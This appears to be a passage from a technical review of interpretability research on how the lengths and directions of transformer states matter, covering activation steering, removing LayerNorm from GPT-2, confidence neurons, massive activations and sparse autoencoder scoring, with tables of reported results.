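A model may respond mainly to direction and still store some concepts in the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, looked for such concepts in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs) to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on four datasets. One probe received the raw state h, another the direction h/‖h‖, and a third only the norm ‖h‖.

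| Model and task | Raw state | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, truthfulness | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, sentiment (IMDB) | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, toxicity | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the norm changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Using the norm alone gave an accuracy of 45 to 58 percent, close to guessing. In the part-of-speech test that Vardhan and Teja ran on Pythia-410M, accuracy was 81.6 percent with direction alone and 82.3 percent with the full state. The norm alone gave 29.7 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing, so it carried a little grammatical information.

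In the Llama and Qwen models, the probe comparison is a weak test of whether the norm matters. At the layer where Aparin and Gaintseva later intervened, the norm of a prompt's last token varied by only 6 to 9 percent between prompts. Dividing states by nearly equal norms hardly changes how they compare, so a probe should do equally well with or without the division. Gemma is a stronger test because its norms varied by 53 percent, and its raw and direction-only probes still matched closely. This is good evidence that these concepts do not depend on the norm, but it does not cover other kinds of feature, such as a count or a token's position in the text.

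### Steering with a fixed angle

Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the length of states while controlling how strongly they expressed a concept. Activation steering pushes a model towards a behaviour by moving its states along a concept direction during generation. The usual method adds a fixed multiple of that direction, which changes both the angle and the norm. They separated the two with the formula

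y = β‖h‖ · (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here s is the concept direction, and v is the direction of the rest of the state, at right angles to s. γ is the cosine between the new state y and s, and β multiplies the length. With γ fixed, changing β changes the length of y but not its direction. In the experiments, s was the difference between the average states for positive and negative examples, and the formula was applied to every token three quarters of the way through the network.

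The table shows the average perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of its value without steering.

| Cosine with the concept, γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Length made little difference to weak steering. With stronger steering, at a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the state by 20 percent cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Scores on the target behaviour changed by at most 2.5 points across the four lengths. But even the best setting at this strength left perplexity more than 80 times its normal value, which is too high for the steering to be usable.

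Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information a state can hold, so a strongly expressed concept displaces everything else unless the norm increases. This can't be true of the next block's input, because normalization produces the same vector for any β.

Another possible explanation is that turning the state shrinks its old content relative to later updates. If the original state is at right angles to the concept, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 while preserving its norm multiplies the raw level of everything else in it by √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71. Later blocks write at their usual scale, so their updates are about 1.4 times as large relative to what is left. Lengthening the state by 20 percent restores the rest to 0.86 of its original level, and lengthening it by 40 percent would restore it fully. On this account, the best length would be 1.05 times the original at a cosine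 of 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. The table roughly fits these values, although the largest length tested was 1.2.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tried adding just enough of the concept direction to reach the chosen cosine, which leaves the rest of the state at its original raw level. At high strengths, this usually gave much lower perplexity than the norm-preserving version, and the models kept more of their general knowledge. The next block's input was the same in both versions, so any difference must have come from the later sums.

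When they added the same amount of the concept direction to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference to perplexity, which is harder to reconcile with their other results. Preserving the norm was also not enough to prevent damage. Turning every state by the same angle did much more damage than adding a fixed vector and restoring the norm, even when the average cosine was the same. How far each token turns therefore seems to matter as well as its length.

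### Information about length that rescaling misses

Together, these experiments are good evidence that a change in direction usually affects the output more than an equal change in length, particularly late in the network. They don't show that a state's natural length is irrelevant. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that suppressing the tokens with the highest norms consistently harmed reasoning. But this experiment used the norm only to choose which tokens to suppress, and suppressing them changed much more than their length. In many models the first token has the largest norm and acts as an attention sink, so suppressing it could harm reasoning for that reason alone.

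Rescaling a whole state also cannot show whether a block computes the state's length indirectly, from a component that has the same raw level at every token. Doubling the state doubles that component too, so its normalized level stays the same, as does the rest of the block's input.

To test for this, the experimenter would have to hold that component fixed and stretch the rest of the state, which changes the direction. A probe that receives only the direction could use the same component to recover the length. So separating a state into length and direction does not fully separate the information each carries.

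## Experiments that freeze, remove or replace normalization

Researchers can also change the normalization step instead of the states. Some hold its divisor fixed, some remove the step from a trained model, and some train new models with a different step in its place. These experiments test how much error comes from treating normalization as a constant rescaling in an analysis, and how a model performs without it.

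### What a frozen divisor hides

Direct logit attribution freezes the final normalization's divisor, so it misses one effect of removing a component. If an attention head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the state, removing it shortens the state. The divisor then shrinks, and the final normalization scales up everything that remains.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) came across this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Removing a component from a language model often changes the output by less than the component's own contribution, as if the rest of the network had compensated, which is called self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head and froze every later component except the final divisor, the change in the divisor alone recovered a significant part of the lost logit. They had expected later heads and MLP blocks to account for nearly all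 of the self-repair.

For a head whose output goes straight to the final state, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δa

Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and Δa is the change in the head's direct logit attribution score. The formula measures each logit relative to the average logit. Suppose the logit is 12, the head's score is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The smaller divisor adds 0.24, and removing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.27, so almost half of the head's contribution seems to be missing. If S/S′ were 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.08, even though the head had supported the correct token.

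The size of the effect depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tried the head's output on unrelated text, its average output, and zero. They tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where its score was highest. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens with the output from unrelated text, 99 percent with the average and 100 percent with zero. Setting another last-layer head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, as in the second example above.

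Across many layers of several models, the change in the divisor compensated for around 30 percent of the removed head's score on average. This figure is rough. The percentage becomes extreme when the score is close to zero, so Rushing and Nanda used only the top 2 percent of tokens and capped each value between 0 and 100 percent. Because the compensation often exceeded the head's whole score, they note that the average could partly reflect full compensation in about 30 percent of cases. The paper's summary instead describes the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

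Some of the remaining self-repair came from MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's contribution and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's score in over 40 percent of the cases tested. These neurons respond to the missing head, whereas the divisor changes through arithmetic alone. Rushing and Nanda therefore warn against treating all self-repair as learned behavior. They suggest that experimenters avoid setting outputs to zero, or freeze the divisor when they remove a component.

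Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in direct logit attribution in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's attribution score for the correct token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and recomputed LayerNorm. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the true change (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 66 percent). Subtracting an output is the same as setting it to zero, which tends to disturb the divisor most, so the error might be smaller if the output were replaced with an average one.

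### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

If the changing divisor causes the error, a model with a constant divisor should not have it. Heimersheim built such a model from GPT-2 Small in 2024 by replacing LayerNorm with

(xᵢ − μ) · gᵢ / σ̄ + bᵢ

where σ̄ is a fixed number, the average standard deviation over many tokens. With a fixed divisor, one can merge the whole step into the neighbouring weights.

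Making this replacement everywhere at once left the model's loss undefined or far above 20, compared with about 10.8 for uniform guessing. Heimersheim instead replaced one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned the model briefly after each replacement. The first token and the end-of-text token have much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so Heimersheim gave them their own constant until late in the process. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. On the Pile, a large text collection, the best version had a loss of 2.90, compared with 2.85 for a model that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of fine-tuning. Heimersheim estimated that this difference was equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

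Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes. They first removed the normalization before the MLP blocks, layer by layer, then the normalization of the inputs to queries and keys, then that of the inputs to values, and finally the one before the unembedding. This took 145 removals in GPT-2 XL. Because the standard deviations drift during fine-tuning, they kept updating each constant until they removed the corresponding normalization. They also added a penalty for differences in standard deviation between tokens, because an early version without it failed on the larger models.

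The table gives the loss on a filtered version of the Pile. The control had the same number of fine-tuning steps but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 157 million | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 259 million | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 310 million | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 413 million | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

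The loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only 0.03. The model has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as many fine-tuning tokens. In GPT-2 Large, most of the increase in loss also appeared in the control, so that part came from fine-tuning rather than the missing LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap between the controls and the models without LayerNorm, which suggests that LayerNorm provides a small lasting benefit.

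On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 passages caused the high average. They contained tabs, form feeds or other formatting characters in combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached several million. This probably happened because LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, and therefore the size of the logits, while a constant divisor does not. The filter removed this kind of text, so the increase of 0.03 excludes the inputs on which normalization mattered most.

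In a model without LayerNorm, each block receives the raw state divided by a constant (after the mean subtraction). A raw level of 8 therefore has the same effect on the next block at every token, whatever else the state contains. Removing LayerNorm reduced performance only slightly, so in the original models the norms of ordinary tokens at any one depth were probably similar enough that normalized levels were already roughly proportional to raw ones. But the fine-tuning, and the penalty in particular, also made the norms more alike, so the altered models are only indirect evidence about the originals.

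Heimersheim took the small loss as evidence that freezing the divisor probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The later results count against this, because a model can learn to work with a constant divisor even if the original used a changing one, and the 49 percent error shows that the divisor matters when one removes a component.

All these removals were in small, old models. The largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. Even at that size, the method needed careful tuning, and training sometimes failed because gradients exploded, most often when LayerNorm was being removed from the value path. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the narrower title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and claims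 only that these models can perform comparably without it.

Two papers develop the method. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalization steps from a GPT-2-scale model that uses sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give some tokens exactly zero attention. After fine-tuning on 1.3 billion tokens, its loss was 0.009 higher. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) gradually turns each normalization step into a linear map, an approach Heimersheim had suggested for avoiding sudden jumps in the loss.

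### Attribution patching

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small reduced the error of direct logit attribution from 49 percent to exactly zero. The error must be zero because the path from the final state to the logits is now linear. Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to improve as well.

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two people gives something to the other. They run the model on the second prompt but replace one internal vector with its value from the first. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first prompt, that vector carries information about the difference. Each vector needs its own run, so testing thousands is slow.

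Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each vector a,

estimated effect = gradient at a₂ · (a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are its values on the first and second prompts, and the gradient says how quickly the output changes as a moves away from a₂. The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line, and normalization bends that line. In the earlier example of a state with raw levels of 3 and 4, adding 12 along a third direction lowered the first feature's normalized level from 0.60 to 0.23 (leaving out the constant √n). But a tiny step in that direction leaves the norm almost unchanged, so the gradient estimates that the effect on the first feature is zero.

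Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts of this kind, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. Removing LayerNorm did not help. The reduction in total error at each layer averaged −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that other nonlinear steps probably cause most of the error. The softmax in attention and the activation functions in the MLP blocks are obvious candidates. The test used one small model and one task, on which these other steps may matter more than usual.

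### Confidence neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that affect the output almost entirely through the divisor in the final layer normalization. Earlier researchers had noticed some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP block with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Weight decay should shrink large weights that do nothing, so these neurons probably had some other use.

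The confidence neurons (also known as entropy neurons) write almost exclusively to directions in the residual stream that barely affect any logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions, even though its unembedding turns only 768 entries into 50,257 logits. Together, these directions form an approximate null space of the unembedding.

Suppose the final state has norm 20 and a confidence neuron adds 15 in the null space. The norm rises to 25, and the final normalization multiplies everything else by 20/25, or 0.8. If the top token's logit was 2 above the runner-up's, the gap shrinks to 1.6, and the top token goes from 7.4 times as likely as the runner-up to 5.0 times. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the prediction is less confident.

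Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by setting each neuron to its average activation, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random neurons from the last layer, freezing the divisor made no significant difference to their effect on the loss. For six confidence neurons it made a large difference, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. Direct logit attribution would miss most of what these neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

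The neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident errors. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, which a model can predict very confidently by using the first copy. When they capped this neuron's activation at its first-copy average, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron's activation depended on the attention heads that detect repetition, and disabling three of them lowered it nearly to its first-copy level.

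A confidence neuron writes in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, but the write still affects the prediction through its length relative to the rest of the state. An analyst who measures only the component of the state that directly affects the logits would see no change when the neuron writes, although the prediction becomes less certain.

Removing LayerNorm disables the confidence neurons. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after the removal, and their weights were still large. Setting all three to their average activation lowered the entropy of the original model's predictions by more than 3 percent but had no effect on entropy in the model without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm also lowered the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions from 2.86 to 2.53, so the model became more confident, and its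 confidence matched its accuracy less well.

The disabled neurons do not account for all of the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues set the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small control to their averages, the control's entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in the loss remained. In GPT-2 XL, the overconfidence almost disappeared. Entropy fell only from 2.40 to 2.38 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.36 after fine-tuning alone.

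*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some sparse autoencoder entries in the null space also change the entropy through RMSNorm, while others have almost no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions largely share the same confidence neurons, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), disabling the neurons switched a model between relying on the prompt and relying on knowledge from training more often than disabling random neurons did. Rescaling the logits alone can't change the top answer, so some of these neurons may do more than adjust confidence.

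### How RMSNorm changes extreme tokens

A massive activation also acts through the divisor, but it makes the divisor so large that the rest of the state shrinks to near zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes what RMSNorm does to a token with a massive activation. Suppose a state with 4,096 entries has two large values, 1,000 and 600, and all its other entries have size 1. Its norm is about 1,168. After RMSNorm with gains of 1, the large entries become 54.8 and 32.9, and the others shrink to about 0.05.

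A second token might have large values of 1,500 and 900 and other entries with completely different signs. Its large entries also become 54.8 and 32.9, and the others shrink to 0.04, so the next block receives almost the same vector for both tokens. In trained models, the ratios between the large coordinates are nearly fixed, so RMSNorm turns extreme tokens into vectors that are sparse (only a few entries matter) and almost constant. The raw size of these tokens can then grow much further with little effect on the next block.

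These nearly constant vectors are useful for attention sinks. An attention head computes a token's key from its normalized vector, so the keys of extreme tokens hardly vary from one text to another. These keys occupy only one or two dimensions, so a head can easily separate them from ordinary keys and direct its unneeded attention to the extreme tokens.

The first token can develop extreme activations more easily than later tokens because it attends only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, regardless of meaning. In Qwen3 8B, the large values appear at the 14th of 72 blocks, and two of the last three blocks write nearly equal values of the opposite sign. Precise erasure is difficult when a block's input doesn't include the raw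 level, but here the level varies so little that the weights can probably store the amount to subtract.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with changed normalization, each on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
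| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output (peri-norm) | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

An extra RMSNorm on each block's output limits how much the block can write at once. It made the largest activation about seven times smaller, with slightly better perplexity and nearly as many sinks. The third design reduced the activation much further. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as confirmation that models create massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But entries may also stay small because the values and the MLP blocks read the raw state in this design, so an entry in the thousands would disrupt them directly.

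DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately:

xᵢ → tanh(αxᵢ)

where α is a learned number. The function is nearly straight for small values and levels off at 1 and −1. There is no shared divisor, so a large value in one entry cannot shrink the others. Raw size also matters directly. With α at 0.5, an entry of 1 becomes 0.46 and an entry of 2 becomes 0.76, whereas RMSNorm would give the same result if the whole state doubled. A block in such a model can therefore read absolute levels until they reach the flat part of the curve. The model performed as well as the pre-norm one, which suggests that a 7-billion-parameter language model doesn't need its blocks to ignore the length of the stream.

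The DynamicTanh model had the most attention sinks despite its small activations, so sinks don't depend on massive activations. Baroni and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 Medium. With LayerNorm, the first token's norm rose from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, while without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the network. But removing LayerNorm only reduced the share of heads with at least 30 percent of their attention on the first token from 55 to 45 percent. The norms were also smaller in runs without the penalty on uneven standard deviations, so the penalty was not the only cause.

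Massive activations can also grow without producing more sinks, so their raw size is a poor predictor of how much attention a token receives. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell from 46 to 34 percent and perplexity rose slightly. When they computed the training loss only on tokens with at least 1,024 positions of context, the largest activation reached 38,470 and the sink ratio dropped to 13 percent.

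## Dictionaries that read the accumulated state

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the accumulated state before normalization, although some train it only on the update that a layer adds. An SAE trained on the accumulated state receives the vector at its full length, whereas the next block receives it only after normalization. This difference matters because people often treat a dictionary entry's activation level as the amount of a feature present at a token.

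### How length enters the score

Before the threshold, an entry with detecting vector w gives the state x a score of

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. If a state doubles in length without turning, all of these scores double, although the next block's input stays the same.

Suppose an entry for "French" has a w of length 1. One token's state has norm 50 and a cosine of 0.2 with w, and another's has norm 200 and a cosine of 0.08. Their scores are 10 and 16, so the second token scores higher for French. But after RMSNorm with gains of 1, the next block's input has a component along w of 0.2√n for the first token and 0.08√n for the second. With a threshold of 12, the entry would be inactive on the first token, even though that token has the larger French component after normalization.

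Dividing the whole dataset by one constant doesn't fix this. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, divides the training vectors by a constant so that their mean squared norm is 1. This lets the same training settings work at layers whose norms differ by orders of magnitude. But if the constant is 100, the French scores become 0.10 and 0.16, and the second is still 1.6 times the first.

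Rescaling each token separately does fix this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, subtracted the mean of each vector's entries and scaled the vector to length 1. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes scaling each input to norm √n. With inputs of length 1, the two French scores would be 0.2 and 0.08. But the SAE then reconstructs a vector without its original length, so anyone putting the reconstruction back into the model has to store the length separately.

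Vector length also affects which entries are active. In a BatchTopK SAE, a common type, all the tokens in a batch share a fixed number of active entries, which go to the highest scores. Tokens with longer vectors have higher scores, so they get more of the active entries.

### Scoring mainly by angle

Naihin and Stambler, who had found that exchanging directions between tokens changed Qwen3-8B's output far more than exchanging norms, designed an SAE with the score

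s · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w) + c

Here s is a learned scale, c sets the threshold, and x is measured from the constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The learned exponent a controls how much length affects the score. At a = 0 only the angle matters, and at a = 1 the score is an ordinary inner product. At a = 0.26, doubling a state's norm raises the first term by 20 percent. One version uses a single a for the whole dictionary, and another learns a separate a for each entry.

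An SAE cannot discard length entirely because it must reconstruct the state at its original size. In an early test at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, where the average norm is about 400, an SAE using a plain cosine score explained less than 1 percent of the variance, and 97 percent of its dictionary entries were never active. Adding a fixed scale raised the variance explained to 45 percent, but 76 percent of the entries remained inactive.

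The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text and 65,536 dictionary entries, with an average of 80 active per token. The standard SAE and both new versions each explained 77 percent of the variance. Naihin and Stambler then measured how well the single best entry could predict each label in eight labelled datasets. Average accuracy over three training runs was 0.667 for the standard SAE, 0.808 with a shared a, and 0.813 with separate values. The table gives the results by task for one run.

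| Task | Standard | Shared a | Separate a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the text | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Programming language | 0.515 | 0.700 | 0.813 |
| Biographies (average of three sets) | 0.613 | 0.779 | 0.795 |
| News topic | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.735 |
| Product category in reviews | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The standard SAE scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in three smaller experiments that used the same model, layer, dictionary size and number of training tokens. The new SAE did better each time, by 7 to 12 points. On Gemma-2-2B the advantage was 3.4 points. Individual entries were no easier to interpret. When one language model described an entry and another used the description to predict where the entry would be active, about a fifth of the entries passed in each of the three dictionaries.

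The shared exponent settled at 0.258, and the separate ones averaged 0.076, with none above 0.5. Training raised a from its starting value of zero, although Naihin and Stambler say that training drives it towards zero. At layer 27, the average of the separate exponents was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, and may still have been rising. Starting some runs at a = 1 would show whether training brings a down to a low value. Even then, the exponent would show how much length the SAE needs for reconstruction, not how much the language model uses.

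### Entries that detect length

To compare the dictionaries, Naihin and Stambler paired entries that pointed in similar directions and were active on similar tokens. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 working entries, 55,789 had no partner in the new dictionary. These unmatched entries had 86 percent of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, compared with 57 percent for the new SAE's unmatched entries.

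A few tokens with extremely large norms probably account for much of this. The tokens on which the standard SAE's unmatched entries were active had an average norm of 9,689, 48 times the overall average of about 200. Even if the quarter of tokens with the largest norms accounted for the entire total, their average would be only about 800. The activity must therefore be concentrated on a few tokens with norms far larger than the rest of that quarter, and attention sinks are the obvious candidates.

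The standard SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter were also poor, at 9.5 times the length of the originals. Naihin and Stambler report that its error there was about 185 times the variance within that quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the SAE explaining 77 percent of the variance overall. If both figures cover the same tokens, the variance within the longest quarter would have to be less than 1/200 of the variance across all tokens. The overall figure may exclude the most extreme tokens.

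When Naihin and Stambler limited both dictionaries to matched entries, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. They conclude that the standard SAE never learns most of the features behind the gap. But another of their experiments points to a different explanation. They swapped the scoring rules of two SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, leaving the weights unchanged.

| Trained with | Read with | Variance explained | Accuracy of best entry |
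|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Inner product | Angle-based score | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Angle-based score | Angle-based score | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Angle-based score | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the score used for reading. The standard SAE must therefore have learned directions nearly as useful, but the inner product made them harder to use. The pairing method could have missed this, because an entry with the right direction counts as unmatched if length distorts where it is active. The swap makes the reconstruction much worse, so it is not a practical fix.

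Tokens with larger norms also have more influence on training, because the gradient of w · x with respect to w is x itself. To test whether this caused the gap, Naihin and Stambler divided each token's contribution to the standard SAE's loss by its norm or its squared norm. Accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536 respectively, compared with 0.648 for the angle-based SAE. Across probes with one, two or five entries, the reweighting closed at most 6.8 percent of the gap, so unequal gradients are not the main cause.

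Competition between tokens explains part of the angle-based score's advantage. If each token has its own fixed number of active entries, its length multiplies all of its scores equally and, apart from the thresholds, can't change their order. Under that rule the advantage fell from 12 points to 7. With a variant that selected entries by absolute value, also separately for each token, the advantage was still 14 points. Even when the right entries are selected, their strengths grow with length, and a probe that compares texts has to use those strengths.

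### Sentiment, LayerNorm and shifts in length

Naihin and Stambler suggest that the standard SAE did better on sentiment because length carries some information about sentiment. The evidence for this is weak. Only the version with separate exponents did worse, and the one with a shared exponent scored slightly above the standard SAE. The sentiment result also comes from a single training run. In the probe experiments by Aparin and Gaintseva, the norm alone predicted sentiment barely better than guessing.

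The second exception is the deep layers of LayerNorm models, where the angle-based SAE lost its advantage in probing. Naihin and Stambler also ran a test without labelled data. They removed one entry's direction from many states, measured how much the output changed, and checked whether the cosine or the inner product predicted the change better. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was the better predictor for nearly all entries at layer 8 but for only 40 percent at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, the share of entries it predicted better rose from about 44 percent at layer 9 to 78 percent at layer 27.

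They suggest, without testing it directly, that LayerNorm's mean subtraction preserves some information about length that RMSNorm erases. This is inconsistent with the formula, because LayerNorm discards overall scale just as RMSNorm does, and no block receives the mean it subtracts. That is why Jiang and colleagues could convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm without changing what the models compute.

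The difference must therefore come from what these models learned, or from how the experiments measured it. A block with either kind of normalization could infer a state's length from a component whose raw level is the same at every token, and the LayerNorm models may have learned to do this. The comparison was also uneven, because the SAEs for Pythia and Falcon were trained on only 5 million tokens, compared with 50 or 500 million for Qwen. When Naihin and Stambler compared only Qwen tokens of similar norm, the cosine did better for only 40 to 70 percent of entries, so the high figures for deep layers partly reflect differences in norm between tokens. Repeating the test on a Pythia model converted to RMSNorm would show whether discarding the mean contributes to the difference.

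The angle-based SAE is also less robust to changes in length. When Naihin and Stambler multiplied the norms by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, its variance explained fell by 4.5 to 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 to 3.4 percent for the standard SAE. The scoring formula may explain this. If a state doubles in length, the inner product used by the standard SAE doubles too, so the reconstruction grows by roughly the right amount. With a at 0.26, the angle-based SAE's strengths grow by only about 20 percent, so its reconstruction is too short.

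### When one direction holds most of the variance

Massive activations cause a separate problem, because a few tokens with very long activation vectors dominate the squared error that SAE training minimizes. If one token in a hundred has a vector 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for 99 percent of the total squared length.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. In the middle layers, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which a layer's states vary most, accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. In Pythia-1.4B, a state's position along PC1 correlated with its norm at above 0.999, so PC1 there mainly reflects the norm.

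An SAE can get an excellent overall score by rebuilding this one direction. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance, and let U be the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, either in total, along PC1 or in all other directions. Then

U_total = w₁ · U_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · U_rest

The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 is about 1/0.00112, or 893, times the unexplained fraction of the total variance. The SAE explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The approximation was within 0.2 percent of the measured ratio in every model Delisle and Tan checked.

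Normalization makes the state less lopsided before the next block receives it. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component holds 64 percent of the variance at the end of the last layer but only 6 percent after the final normalization. The overall score for the raw state therefore mostly measures a component that normalization then shrinks.

Preprocessing determines how much this affects published dictionaries. The unexplained fraction outside PC1 was typically only 2 to 5 percent above the overall unexplained fraction in *Gemma Scope*, *Llama Scope* and the GPT-2 dictionaries from Gao and colleagues, and about twice the overall figure in Gemma Scope 2. Qwen Scope's developers had removed extremely long tokens from the training data. When Delisle and Tan tested Qwen Scope on all tokens, the fraction outside PC1 was about 99 times the overall figure. When they left out the longest tokens,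 it was about 1.03 times the overall figure.

### Why the most important entries don't recur

SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different dictionaries. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many individual features don't recur across runs, although the subspaces they span largely do. One might expect the features most important to the model to recur most reliably.

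Delisle and Tan found the opposite in seven of the ten models. They measured an entry's importance by how much the language model's loss rose when they set the entry to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important entries had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. (A counterpart is an entry whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original.)

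This happens because many different sets of entries can rebuild PC1 equally well. Suppose a state extends 100 along PC1. One entry pointing along PC1 can rebuild this with a strength of 100. So can two entries tilted 60 degrees to opposite sides, each with a strength of 100, because each contributes 50 along PC1 and 87 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. A TopK SAE limits the number of active entries but not their strengths, so it doesn't favor the single entry when it can activate more entries than it needs. The sideways direction is arbitrary and can differ between runs.

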